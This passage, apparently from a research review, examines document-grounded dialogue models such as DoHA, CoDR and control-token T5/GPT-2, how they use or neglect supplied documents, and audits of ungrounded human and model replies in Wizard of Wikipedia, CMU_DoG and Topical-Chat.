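Here the queries come from the reply so far, the keys and values come from the text the model attends to, and k is the number of entries in a key vector. The softmax turns the match between a query and each key into weights that add up to 1. Each attention layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, with separately learned parameters, and combines the results.

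One decoder layer of DoHA performs four operations in order, starting from h_x, the vectors for the reply so far:

1. h = F(SelfAttention(h_x, h_x, h_x))
2. h = F(CrossAttention_Cxt(h, h_c, h_c))
3. h = F(CrossAttention_Doc(h, h_d, h_d))
4. h = F(FFN(h))

FFN is a small network that processes each position separately. F adds the operation's output to its input and rescales the sum. An ordinary BART layer has one cross-attention step in place of DoHA's steps 2 and 3. Step 3 uses the output of step 2 as its queries, so the model attends to the document after attending to the conversation.

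Prabhumoye explains that the extra weights are there because documents are usually longer than the conversation. The new layer starts as a copy of BART's trained cross-attention, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch, and the two layers can then diverge during fine-tuning.

Step 3 must distribute a total weight of 1 over h_d in every layer. Like ordinary attention, it reserves no share of that weight for the document, because h_d also includes the conversation's tokens and the layer could place all of its weight on them. Because F adds the input back, the model could also learn to make the output of step 3 negligible. Encoding the document alone would have reserved the weight for the document, but then the encoder could not have used the conversation to bring out the document's relevant parts.

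### Scores on three datasets

In Wikipedia update generation, the direct input is a passage from a Wikipedia article and the document is a news article. The model has 580,000 training examples and has to write the sentence that a Wikipedia editor added. The other two datasets are CMU_DoG and Wizard of Wikipedia. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a "wizard" with access to Wikipedia passages talks to an "apprentice" who wants to learn about a topic. For each of the wizard's turns, the document is the opening paragraphs of seven articles that a search system found for the last two turns. The test set is split into topics that also occur in training ("seen") and topics that do not ("unseen").

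The table gives BLEU scores for sequences of up to four words (BLEU-4). The earlier dialogue system comes from *Low-Resource Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) and has separate components for the conversation and the document.

| Dataset | Earlier system | BART | CoDR | DoHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia updates | 1.23 | 9.20 | 11.31 | 10.86 |
| CMU_DoG | 1.20 | 16.91 | 20.68 | 20.90 |
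| Wizard, seen topics | 5.50 | 7.75 | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| Wizard, unseen topics | 4.30 | 6.23 | 6.35 | 6.60 |

DoHA improved on BART by 24% on CMU_DoG, but by only about 6% on each part of Wizard. CoDR, which adds no attention layer, got nearly all of the same gain on CMU_DoG and beat DoHA on Wikipedia updates. Most of the improvement therefore came with the second encoding of the conversation, which contains nothing from the document.

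The CMU_DoG scores also have an odd feature. BLEU-n is the geometric mean of the match rates p₁ to pₙ for sequences of one to n words, multiplied by a penalty B for short output. It follows that

B · pₙ = (BLEU-n)ⁿ / (BLEU-(n−1))ⁿ⁻¹,

so the published scores reveal the match rate at each length, apart from the constant B:

| Match rate (%) | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
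| CMU_DoG, BART | 23.8 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| CMU_DoG, DoHA | 27.3 | 19.4 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Wizard seen, BART | 23.9 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Wizard seen, DoHA | 24.1 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

On Wizard, the rate falls steeply with length, as it normally does when two people word the same thing differently. On CMU_DoG, it hardly falls after two words, so almost every two-word match is part of a longer one. Both models must have reproduced long stretches of some references word for word, and DoHA did so more often.

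This could be good use of the document, if the model copied the same sentence from the article that a person had copied, or it could be memory of the training data. Zhao and colleagues count 30 documents in each of the training, validation and test sets, and the dataset covers only 30 films, so the model had already trained on conversations about every film in the test. The scores can't separate the two explanations, but the gain was large on these familiar films and small on Wizard's unseen topics, where the model had to rely on new text.

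### What the human judges preferred

Crowdworkers compared the models in pairs. To judge relevance, they saw the document and the conversation and chose the reply that "contains information from the document and fits the dialogue context coherently".

| Relevance | Preferred DoHA | Preferred BART | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia updates | 30.0% | 24.4% | 45.6% |
| CMU_DoG | 34.4% | 23.3% | 42.3% |
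| Wizard, seen topics | 32.2% | 32.2% | 35.6% |
| Wizard, unseen topics | 26.6% | 30.0% | 43.3% |

Each row is based on 90 judgements. The vote on CMU_DoG was 31 to 21, a margin that would arise by chance about one time in five if the judges had no real preference. Over all four rows, DoHA received 111 votes and BART 99. The researchers warn that the ratings may be noisy, especially on Wizard, where a judge had to search seven passages to check a reply. The question also combines two criteria, so a reply could win because it fitted the conversation better.

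Judges also saw the human reference and picked the output closest to it in meaning. On CMU_DoG they chose BART in 30.0% of cases and DoHA in 27.8%, even though DoHA scored four points higher on BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with the reference.

Fluency was nearly the same for all three models, at 3.64 for BART, 3.71 for CoDR and 3.66 for DoHA on a scale from 1 to 4. Document neglect doesn't show up in fluency ratings, because a reply that ignores the document, like BART's remark about solidarity, can still be good English.

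In another comparison, judges preferred the output of CoDR or DoHA to the human reference, by 31.6% to 22.8% on CMU_DoG and by 37.8% to 33.9% on Wikipedia updates. But they were asked only to pick the text "most appropriate to the given context", so they could have preferred a pleasant reply that used nothing from the document.

### Replies that needed no document

The researchers also read 60 of CoDR's replies on CMU_DoG by hand, ten from each ten-point band of ROUGE-L below 60. They judged 52 of them appropriate to the conversation and sorted those by whether the reply and the human reference were grounded:

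| | Reply grounded | Reply not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Reference grounded | 21 | 2 |
| Reference not grounded | 3 | 26 |

In 47 of the 52 cases, the model matched the person in whether it used the document. The human replies that didn't use the document were mostly follow-up questions, opinions and personal experiences. In one case, a person responded to a remark that the shark in a film was realistic by saying that living near a beach had put them off swimming. The model replied that the film had made it "terrified to go into the ocean for awhile".

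That reply fits the conversation, and a fact from the article might have been out of place. Prabhumoye and colleagues conclude that the conversation usually determines whether a reply should be grounded. If so, forcing the document into every reply would make small talk worse, and counting every ungrounded reply as a failure would overstate how often the model wrongly neglects the document. But the model has never been in the ocean, so when it imitates people who reply from their own experience, it makes up experiences.

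The sample cannot show what CoDR's design contributed, because the researchers did not sort BART's replies in the same way, and BART might have matched people's choices just as well. The sample also left out the replies closest to the references, which scored 60 or more, so the proportions don't describe CoDR's output as a whole.

In a similar reading of 60 Wikipedia updates, by contrast, only 5% of the references were ungrounded, because editors nearly always base their sentences on the news article. Where the reference was grounded, about 85% of the generated updates were at least partly grounded too. In 23% of all cases, the generated update left something out or added something unsupported, and 7% were plainly wrong. In one of these, the reference explained the abbreviation "Y2K", while the model described a conspiracy theory about a secret nuclear attack planned for January 2000.

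### More use of the document, or closer imitation?

When the reference draws on the document, a higher BLEU score could come from imitating the reference or from using the document. The most direct evidence on document use is a small test in the paper's appendix that swaps one document for another. The researchers gave a DoHA model trained on Wizard the question "What do you think of the rising sea levels?" together with one of two unreliable articles. With the first article, the model replied that it was crazy that people believe the oceans will rise while others invest $15 million to live on islands. With the second, its reply called the rise in sea levels a "big money making hoax".

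DoHA clearly responded to its document here. But the researchers picked the handful of articles themselves and did not run BART on them, so the test does not show that the new layer increased the response. The evidence for more document use therefore comes mainly from the relevance votes, which support it on two datasets but are too few to settle the matter. Word matches provide stronger evidence of closer imitation, though the judges of closeness did not confirm it on CMU_DoG.

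It would help to give BART, CoDR and DoHA random documents and compare how far each one's score falls. It would also help to train a version of DoHA whose second layer attends to the conversation alone. If that version did as well as the original, the improvement would come from the additional weights, not from attention to the document.

A reply can use the document and still not be grounded in it. Dziri and colleagues' BEGIN benchmark includes a DoHA reply about Pokémon. According to the document, Ringo Starr and George Carlin, among others, narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and Pokémon has over 750 episodes. DoHA's reply stated that Ringo Starr created Pokémon, George Carlin directed it, and it had 100 episodes. The model took the names from the document but attached them to the wrong programme. In a later human audit, Dziri and colleagues found unsupported content in 72.5% of DoHA's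 replies on CMU_DoG, compared with 81.5% for GPT-2 on joined input.

### Stricter and looser separation

Zhao and colleagues had separated conversation and document more strictly a year earlier, because conversations based on documents are expensive to collect, while ordinary conversations and plain text are plentiful. Only a small part of their model needs the expensive data.

One encoder reads the conversation and another reads the document, and neither sees the other's text. The decoder has three components, each of which proposes a probability for the next word. A language model looks only at the reply so far, which is enough for many function words. A context processor attends to the conversation and can copy from it, and a knowledge processor does the same with the document. A "decoding manager" then chooses between them:

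P(w) = π₁ P_language(w) + π₂ P_conversation(w) + π₃ P_document(w).

When the system is in use, one of the three π values is 1 and the others are 0, so each word comes from a single component. This shows which words came through the document's component. DoHA cannot show this because every word passes through all of its layers. However, nothing requires the manager to select the document's component.

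The team trained 95% of the parameters on 15 million exchanges from Reddit and 5 million Wikipedia articles, then froze them. They used document-based conversations only to train the knowledge processor and the manager. With an eighth of those conversations, the model matched or beat earlier systems on most measures. It also performed well on new topics, with a word-level F1 on Wizard of 18.0 on seen topics and 16.5 on unseen ones, while a competing transformer fell from 16.2 to 11.4. When grounded conversations were scarce, pre-training the document encoder mattered most on unseen topics and least on seen ones, perhaps because the model depends more on the document when the topic is unfamiliar.

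The plain BART baseline, which has no separation, still outscored this system on every dataset where both were tested, with an F1 of 28.2 on unseen topics. BART is a much stronger pre-trained model, so the comparison shows that separation mattered less than the quality of the underlying model, not that separation is harmful.

Fusion-in-decoder, the design that inspired CoDR, separates documents from each other. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, joined the question to each retrieved passage and had the encoder process each pair on its own. The decoder then attended to the results for all passages together. (Su and colleagues' reading-comprehension system for ELI5 encoded its documents in the same way.)

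The main benefit is speed. Self-attention compares every token with every other token in the same text, so encoding 100 passages of 250 tokens separately takes 100 × 250² = 6.25 million comparisons, while encoding them as one text takes 25,000² = 625 million. Izacard and Grave could therefore supply many more passages, and accuracy kept rising as they did, by 3.5 percentage points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, between 10 passages and 100. Using passages found by a simple keyword search, a version with 770 million parameters answered 44.1% of Natural Questions correctly. A model with 11 billion parameters and no documents answered 36.6%.

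So this system made good use of its documents without a layer reserved for them. It combines the question with every passage and uses a single cross-attention over everything. Unlike CMU_DoG, its training data has short answers that the passages often contain. The contrast suggests that training data affects document use more than architecture does, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

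### Raising attention after training

A cleaner way to find out whether attention to the document matters is to change it in a finished model. Hazarika, Namazifar and Hakkani-Tür (2022) did this in *Attention Biasing and Context Augmentation for Zero-Shot Control of Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. They fine-tuned a small BART on joined input, using Topical-Chat, a set of conversations in which crowdworkers received facts to talk about. While the model wrote its replies, they multiplied its cross-attention weights by chosen factors and rescaled them to add up to 1:

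αᵢ′ = bᵢ αᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ αⱼ.

If the supplied fact has 20% of the weight, multiplying that weight by 5 raises its share to 1.0 / 1.8, or 56%, and multiplying it by 50 raises its share to 93%.

Multiplying the fact's attention weight by 5 raised the ROUGE score between reply and fact from 0.22 to 0.28 on common topics and from 0.28 to 0.38 on rare ones. Raising the conversation's weight by the same factor lowered the scores to 0.13 and 0.20. When the fact had more weight, human ratings of how much the reply drew on it rose from 3.43 to 3.84 out of 5, with no significant change in fluency or relevance to the conversation. Unlike DoHA's results, these differences must come from the change in attention, because the model and its inputs were identical in all conditions.

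A factor of 50 raised the ROUGE score to 0.38 on common topics, but it made the model worse at predicting human replies, with perplexity rising from 9.66 to 12.23. Even at a factor of 5, the fact can fit awkwardly into the reply. When one speaker mentioned that a cat in Britain holds the government title of chief mouser, the biased model replied that this was pretty cool and then recited a definition of "politician".

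The experiment also tested the method under favorable conditions. The researchers selected each fact by its similarity to the reply a person had written, and for the human ratings they kept only cases where the two overlapped well. A deployed system has no such reply for selecting facts, and raising attention to an irrelevant document would pull irrelevant material into the answer.

### Document pathways in the models of 2025 and 2026

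Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning that a single stack of layers reads the prompt, including the question and the document, and generates the answer. These models have no cross-attention that a designer could split in two. *UNREAL* (2026), which describes a method for retrieval inside the model, calls decoder-only models "more widely adopted" and notes that a technique tied to cross-attention limits the choice of pre-trained models.

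In a single stack, order matters because each token can attend only to what precedes it. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that in Gemma 3, a decoder-only model from Google, image tokens cannot attend to a question that follows them. Likewise, such a model encodes a text document without using a question that comes after it. CoDR and DoHA avoid this by encoding the document together with the conversation.

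A leading recent encoder-decoder has moved in the opposite direction from DoHA. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, turned Gemma 3 into an encoder-decoder and merged the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one operation, so the reply so far and the encoded input now share a total attention weight of 1. In a test on an earlier model of the family, merging saved 6.5% of the parameters and lowered the average benchmark score from 47.8 to 47.5. Keeping cross-attention separate but using it only in every sixth layer saved fewer parameters and lowered the score to 46.5. On general benchmarks, then, frequent access to the input mattered more than a separate cross-attention layer. These averages do not measure neglect of the document, and even separate cross-attention would not be dedicated to the document, because the encoder receives it together with the question.

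Separate processing of documents is still used mainly in work on retrieval and speed. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) examines whether one pre-trained encoder-decoder can both find the evidence and answer from it, without an external search system. To shorten the input, *REFRAG* (2025) uses a small encoder to condense each chunk of the retrieved passages into one vector. A decoder-only model then reads these vectors alongside the question's tokens, applying the same attention to both.

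Other researchers keep the inputs in one sequence but mark them differently. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of all data tokens by a fixed amount, so that data and instructions remain distinguishable in every later layer. This provides the explicit distinction that Prabhumoye and colleagues found missing without adding a layer, although it is meant to separate instructions from data, not to make the model use a document more.

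Two 2026 papers are closer successors to attention biasing. *OpenDecoder* adjusts attention according to each retrieved document's relevance, which addresses the risk of amplifying a bad one. *Resonant Context Anchoring* enlarges the value vectors of the document's tokens without changing the attention weights, so the same weight carries a stronger signal. It reports significantly more faithful answers from Llama 3 models, including when the document contradicts what the models learned in training.

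*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) lets the model choose which parts of a long document to attend to, in order to save computation. The system divides the document into segments of about 2,000 tokens, and the model writes tags that open all of them, a few named ones, or none. The question stays visible throughout, but the model often writes the final answer with every segment closed, using values it has already extracted.

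## Dialogue data in which people ignored the document

DoHA and BART learned by imitating people's replies. If those people often ignored the document, a model that imitates them well will ignore it too, whatever its architecture. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri and colleagues audited three datasets commonly used to train such models: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU_DoG and Topical-Chat. In each one, more than 60% of the human replies they sampled contained something the supplied passage did not support. They then labelled replies from models trained on the same data.

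### Why workers strayed from the passage

In *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), the wizard sees about 61 candidate sentences from Wikipedia, clicks the one most relevant to the planned reply, and then writes freely. Wizards chose the option "no sentence used" in only 6.2% of turns. They had instructions not to parrot the text and to make it fun and engaging if possible. The topics also invited personal talk, because they came from crowdworkers' sketches of typical speakers, with lines such as "I recently got a cat". In a sample conversation about lifeguards, the wizard passes on a fact about mountain rescues, then mentions having always admired lifeguards and not being a strong swimmer.

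For CMU_DoG, Zhou and colleagues used two arrangements. In the first, only one worker saw the article and had to persuade the other to watch the film or avoid it. In the second, both saw it and were told to imagine they had just watched the film and to show whether they liked it. They were also told not to use anything they knew that was not in the article. That rule is hard to follow while giving an opinion of a film, since the worker's opinion is not in the article. A new section of the article appeared every few turns, but workers did not have to discuss it. In a sample chat about *The Shape of Water*, one worker calls the director a personal favourite and later asks, "Haven't we completed the amount of discussion needed yet?" The researchers classed 1,443 of the 4,112 conversations as low quality because they shared so little wording with the article, but trained their models on all of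 them.

In *Topical-Chat*, a 2019 dataset of about 11,000 conversations, each worker received a reading set that could include Wikipedia introductions, "fun facts" from Reddit and a *Washington Post* article (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023). Pairs of workers had to talk for at least 20 turns and keep the conversation natural and engaging. After each message, the writer marked its source, which could be "Personal Knowledge". The other worker rated the message from "Poor" to "Excellent", and workers earned a bonus for exceptionally good conversations.

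None of these procedures, as described, included checking each claim against the passage. A worker who wanted to be a pleasant conversation partner, or just to finish the task, could offer an opinion without first reading several hundred words.

### What the labels showed

Two students with a background in linguistics labelled 200 randomly chosen replies from the training portion of each dataset. They marked each reply as fully unsupported, partly unsupported, supported, generic or "uncooperative". An uncooperative reply is supported by the passage but does not fit the conversation. In one example, a speaker asks what the wizard does for a living, and the wizard answers with a definition of marketing.

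The students agreed closely. Their Fleiss' kappa, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 on Wizard, 0.85 on CMU_DoG and 0.83 on Topical-Chat.

| Human replies | Wizard | CMU_DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Partly unsupported | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| **All with unsupported content** | **62.0%** | **66.5%** | **63.9%** |
| Supported | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
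| Supported but uncooperative | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Generic | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The team then had four crowdworkers, selected with a test and a pilot round, label 4,000 more replies from Wizard. They chose Wizard because its passages are the quickest to check, averaging 27 words against 215 in CMU_DoG and about 300 in Topical-Chat. The crowdworkers found unsupported content in 74.4% of the replies. Their kappa was 0.75 on 500 replies that three of them labelled independently. The 12-point difference from the students' figure would rarely arise by chance in samples of this size, so the crowdworkers probably judged more strictly. In a later and larger count, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) found 71.4% in *FAITHDIAL*.

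The researchers had already removed the turns in which the wizard chose no sentence, so every Wizard reply they counted was written by a person who had just picked a sentence to work from. Most of these replies still added something to that sentence.

The CMU_DoG figure needs more caution because one worker could not see the article in about half of those conversations, and the audit's description of its sample does not mention excluding that worker's turns. A worker without the article could hardly write a reply that the article supported, except by repeating what the other worker had said.

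The totals are similar for all three datasets, but they hide a large difference in how much people used the passage. Fully unsupported and generic replies contain nothing that the passage supports. Together they make up 25% of the sample from Wizard, 60% from Topical-Chat and 75% from CMU_DoG. Most people in Wizard used the passage and added to it, while most in CMU_DoG did without it. (Prabhumoye and colleagues' reading of 52 CMU_DoG exchanges points the same way, with 29 ungrounded human replies.)

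Dinan and colleagues' models show how much the wizard's chosen sentence helps to predict a Wizard reply. On familiar topics, perplexity on the human replies was 41.8 for a model that saw only the conversation and 23.1 for the best model given the chosen sentence. That lowers the loss by log₂(41.8 / 23.1), or about 0.86 bits per token. On unfamiliar topics, perplexity fell from 87.0 to 32.8, which lowers the loss by 1.4 bits per token. Krishna and colleagues' retrieved paragraphs lowered it by only 0.024. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model can clearly lower its loss on Wizard by using the document, despite the unsupported additions in the human replies.

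However, the benefit depended on having the right sentence. When the model had to find one itself, its best perplexity on familiar topics was 46.5, worse than with no sentence at all.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found an odder result on Topical-Chat. They gave a small model the sentence from the reading set that most resembled the reply it had to predict. Although they used the reply itself to choose the sentence, perplexity on common topics rose from 29.8 to 33.8. The sentences must have contained some useful information, so the model seems to have failed to use it.

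### Opinions, experiences and the word "hallucination"

The annotators also sorted the replies by what the speaker was doing, such as asking a question, stating a fact or giving advice. The most common act in unsupported replies was "disclosure", which covers opinions, feelings and personal experience. It accounted for 50.9% of them in Wizard, 56.2% in CMU_DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. Supported replies mostly stated facts.

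One Topical-Chat worker had a list of facts about Google, including that it uses goats to keep the grass short at its headquarters. The worker wrote that Google's services are good but too intrusive. In CMU_DoG, a worker correctly mentioned that Justin Timberlake is in *The Social Network*, but the passage supplied for that turn does not mention him.

Dziri and colleagues call all of this hallucination, though they accept that sharing opinions is natural in conversation. The word fits the human replies badly, because a hallucination is ordinarily something false that seems real to whoever has it, and most people who disclose a taste or a memory are not making that kind of mistake. A wizard who responds to a definition of surfing with "I absolutely love to surf" is certainly in a position to know and may well be telling the truth.

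Other work uses the term more carefully. Dziri and colleagues chose the more neutral label "not attributable" for the BEGIN benchmark. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper on small models fine-tuned on the output of larger ones, notes that a subjective style may be acceptable in open-ended dialogue, where it can make the conversation more engaging.

The human replies can accurately be called "ungrounded", which doesn't imply that the speaker was wrong. When a model copies them, as with CoDR's invented fear of the ocean, "hallucination" is a fair name, so the training data matter even if the workers did nothing wrong.

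### Did the models do worse than the people?

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on every dataset and DoHA on all but CMU_DoG, for which they used the version DoHA's developers had released. They generated replies by nucleus sampling (p = 0.6), and the same two students labelled 200 of each model's replies. The table gives the share of replies with any unsupported content and, in brackets, the share that were fully unsupported.

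| Dataset | People | DoHA | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard | 62.0% (19.7%) | 68.5% (39.6%) | 81.2% (66.0%) |
| CMU_DoG | 66.5% (61.4%) | 72.5% (62.5%) | 81.5% (75.5%) |
| Topical-Chat | 63.9% (46.8%) | 78.0% (53.0%) | 79.0% (70.5%) |

Both models exceeded the human rate on every dataset, which Dziri and colleagues call amplification. (A third model, trained with control tokens, had a much lower rate on Wizard, 36.0%.)

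GPT-2's increase is much larger than chance would produce in samples of 200. DoHA's increase is clear on Topical-Chat, but its increases of about six points on the other two datasets could easily be due to chance.

The bracketed figures matter more for document neglect. On Wizard, GPT-2's overall rate is 19 points above the human rate, but its share of fully unsupported replies is 46 points above. People usually combined the passage with something of their own, while GPT-2 usually left the passage out. Fully unsupported replies also became twice as common with DoHA.

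Both models mostly produced disclosures, as the people had. For a question about cinematography, with a definition of the term as the document, GPT-2 generated a claim to have practised photography for over 15 years. DoHA's reply used the definition, but only to express enjoyment of "the science and art of motion-picture photography". In a conversation about the acting in *Mean Girls*, DoHA generated the opinion that Rachel McAdams was better than Mark Waters, who directed the film.

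The human replies came from the training data and the models' replies from the test data, so the two groups did not answer the same conversations. This weakens the comparison. Using the same annotators for both helps, but labelling the human replies to the test conversations would have been better.

Two other studies found no amplification in T5. Rashkin and colleagues took 200 Wizard test turns that followed a question. Among replies with a clear meaning, the document fully supported 15.6% of those written by people and 39.8% of those from a fine-tuned T5. In *FAITHDIAL*, human judges found unsupported content in 55.8% of replies from a T5 trained on Wizard, while the paper reports 71.4% for people. The second comparison is loose because the labelling procedures differed. Still, a model trained on ungrounded replies evidently does not have to produce them more often than people do.

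### The gap between GPT-2 and DoHA

On Wizard, DoHA's rate of unsupported content was almost 13 points below GPT-2's. This gap could come partly from DoHA's separate attention to the document and partly from its different base model. DoHA builds on BART, an encoder-decoder, while GPT-2 is decoder-only, and BART and GPT-2 also differ in their pre-training text and objectives. Including a plain BART in the audit would have separated the effect of the extra attention layer from the effect of these differences.

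The nearest substitute is a comparison in *FAITHDIAL* that includes T5, another encoder-decoder with ordinary attention. After each model was trained on Wizard, an automatic classifier flagged 60.1% of GPT-2's replies as unfaithful, 53.2% of DoHA's and 46.5% of T5's. T5 did better than DoHA despite having no special layer. The layer may still have helped DoHA, which is built on BART rather than T5, but the choice of base model seems to matter at least as much.

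### Four suggested causes of amplification

Dziri and colleagues suggested four reasons why a model might exceed the human rate, but did not test them. Researchers have since tested parts of all four, mostly in other settings.

In training, a model predicts each word of a reply from the earlier words a person wrote. In use, it relies on its own earlier words instead, a mismatch known as exposure bias. If it opens a reply with "I love", the rest has to be about a personal taste, which the document can't supply.

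Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured how such errors build up. Let ε be a model's average error per word when the preceding text comes from a person. Over T words of its own text, the total error R then lies in the range

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε.

The lower limit applies if errors do not build up, and the upper limit applies if each error raises the chance of the next as much as possible. The team had a small GPT-2 continue 20,000 openings of Wikipedia articles and measured its errors against a version fine-tuned on such articles. Total error grew almost as fast as the square of the length. When the model always took the most probable word, its error was 61% above the lower limit.

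Exposure bias is therefore real in GPT-2, but these texts ran to 512 tokens and involved no document. Errors have far less room to build up in a dialogue reply of about 20 words. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) found that after an early error, language models make further mistakes that they can identify as mistakes. It gives exposure bias as the likely reason, but it also studied a different task.

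**Likelihood training on noisy replies.** The cross-entropy loss heavily penalizes a model for giving a training reply very little probability. The model therefore has to give some probability to every kind of reply in the data, including replies that ignore the document.

This hypothesis has the most direct test. Dziri and colleagues trained T5 on Wizard with loss truncation, which drops the examples with the highest loss. The share of replies with unsupported content fell from 55.8% to 42.5%, and training on corrected replies instead lowered it to 23.2%. Noisy replies clearly cause much of the problem. But a model that reproduced the noise exactly would match the human rate, so noise alone does not explain why GPT-2 exceeded it.

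One conjecture is that models often give the correct reply the highest probability, but random sampling then leads them to a different one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, a 2022 review, links top-k sampling, which draws each word from the k most probable ones, to more hallucination. By Arora and colleagues' measure, however, sampling had 39% excess error, compared with 61% for always taking the most probable word. That measure compares the text with another model's predictions rather than with a document, so both findings can be right.

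Excluding unlikely words could also increase neglect. Suppose a model assigns a 62% probability to an opening word that leads to personal talk and 38% to one that leads to the document. With p at 0.6, nucleus sampling keeps only the first word, so every reply turns personal. The audit used a single setting, so it can't show which effect was stronger.

**Bias from pre-training.** The last suggested cause is that internet text shapes a model's habits before it is trained on any grounded conversation. *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) examines one form of this, in which memorized knowledge enters the reply when the document is only partly relevant or contains extra material. Its method estimates the effect of mismatched knowledge and subtracts it during generation, which reduced hallucination without much loss in dialogue quality.

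Memorized facts could explain replies that add outside information, but not why GPT-2 generated a claim to have done photography for 15 years. The model could have learned to generate such claims from first-person writing on the internet or from the workers' disclosures about themselves in the fine-tuning conversations. To distinguish between these two sources, researchers would have to pre-train the same architecture on different text and fine-tune each version on the same conversations.

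## Control tokens and corrected training replies

In the audit, the model with control tokens produced unsupported content on Wizard of Wikipedia less than half as often as ordinary GPT-2. Both models learned from the same human replies, but the control-token model also received labels for how closely each reply kept to its document. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. Later papers call it CTRL, after an older language model that used similar labels.

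### Labelling replies instead of discarding them

The obvious way to stop a model learning from ungrounded replies is to delete them, but that would remove most of Wizard. Of its 73,571 training replies, 44% use the first person, and an automatic classifier judged that the document entailed only 23%. (A document entails a reply if the reply must be true whenever the document is.) Rashkin and colleagues therefore kept every reply and had software add three control tokens to the start of the model's input:

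- The voice token records whether the reply contains a first-person singular pronoun such as "I".
- The overlap token records what share of the reply's words also occur in the document. The software ranks all replies by this share and divides them into a high, a medium and a low third.
- The entailment token records whether the classifier thinks the document entails the reply.

In one training example, the document is the sentence "Many refer to Duncan as the greatest Spurs player of all time." The wizard called Tim Duncan "my boy Timmy D", agreed that he was the greatest Spurs player, and added that David Robinson didn't count because he retired just as the wizard started watching. The reply contains "I", so it gets the first-person token. Only 6 of its 24 words (25%) occur in the document, compared with an average of 43%, so it probably belongs to the third with the lowest overlap. The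 document doesn't mention Robinson, so the classifier should mark the reply as not entailed.

The model is trained with the usual loss but now learns p(x | c, d, t), where t stands for the control tokens. The tokens indicate when a reply is chatty, so the model can learn to produce personal talk only after the first-person token. They also make the document more useful for prediction. After the high-overlap token, most words of the reply come from the document, so a model that ignores the document has a high loss. After training, the developers always supply the tokens for a reply with no first person, high overlap and entailment.

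The control tokens changed how T5 replied to a user who wrote that growing up as a redhead was tough but that things were getting better. The document it was given states that red hair occurs naturally in 1–2% of people. Without tokens, T5 replied that it loves red hair, which is "so common". With only the high-overlap token, it replied that it had red hair itself. With all three, it gave only the percentage, which was accurate but cold toward someone who had just mentioned a hard childhood.

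### The developers' own evaluation

Human raters scored 100 replies from each version of T5 on a scale from 1 to 5, with three raters per reply. The comparison included resampling, in which the system draws up to ten replies and stops at the first that passes all three checks.

| Version of T5 | Relevance | Faithfulness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| Control tokens | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
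| Resampling | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Both | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |

With the control tokens, faithfulness rose by one point, while relevance to the conversation fell by 0.18, a small but statistically significant loss. Fluency was almost perfect throughout.

Some of the published examples suggest a larger problem than the averages do. One user asked when a chemist had made Chanel's first perfume. Plain T5 answered that it was in the 1920s, while T5 with tokens copied the document's whole sentence about a scent that would "epitomize the flapper". Another user asked, "have you ever snowboarded?" According to the document, the sport's popularity in the United States had been declining since 2007. GPT-2 with tokens replied, "yes, it's popular in the united states." This reply avoids the first person but still implies that the model has snowboarded, and it gets the trend wrong.

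None of the three labels measures whether a reply fits the conversation. Word overlap with the document correlated at 0.83 with the raters' faithfulness scores, but at only 0.05 with their relevance scores. A reply can therefore match all three tokens without answering the user.

An experiment in the paper's appendix also weakens the case against deleting data. The researchers trained T5 on only the 12,000 or so replies that passed all three checks, about a sixth of the total. On familiar topics, the classifier judged 91.9% of this model's output entailed, compared with 89.0% for T5 with tokens, and the model's BLEU-4 score was 8.8 compared with 8.6. Deleting the other replies thus worked at least as well as using tokens on these measures, though no human raters judged the output. Tokens do still let one model write in several styles.

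### The audit and the copied passages

Dziri and colleagues had no access to the original code, so they built their own version on GPT-2 after discussions with its developers. In the table, "unresponsive" replies are the ones that the audit labelled uncooperative. (Generic replies make up the rest.)

| Dataset and model | Unsupported content | Supported, responsive | Supported, unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|
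| Wizard, GPT-2 | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Wizard, with tokens | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |
| CMU_DoG, GPT-2 | 81.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| CMU_DoG, with tokens | 67.0% | 13.5% | 17.0% |
| Topical-Chat, GPT-2 | 79.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Topical-Chat, with tokens | 65.2% | 12.1% | 20.7% |

On Wizard, the share of supported replies rose by 46 percentage points, but 38 of those points were replies that didn't fit the conversation. Supported replies that did fit rose by only 8 points and remained rarer than among people, at 24.1%.

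Most of the unresponsive replies copied large parts or all of the document. Even some replies that the annotators accepted came close to doing so. For example, when asked what it thought about cinematography, the model wrote "You're right", gave the document's full definition, including "other electromagnetic radiation", and ended with "What about you?"

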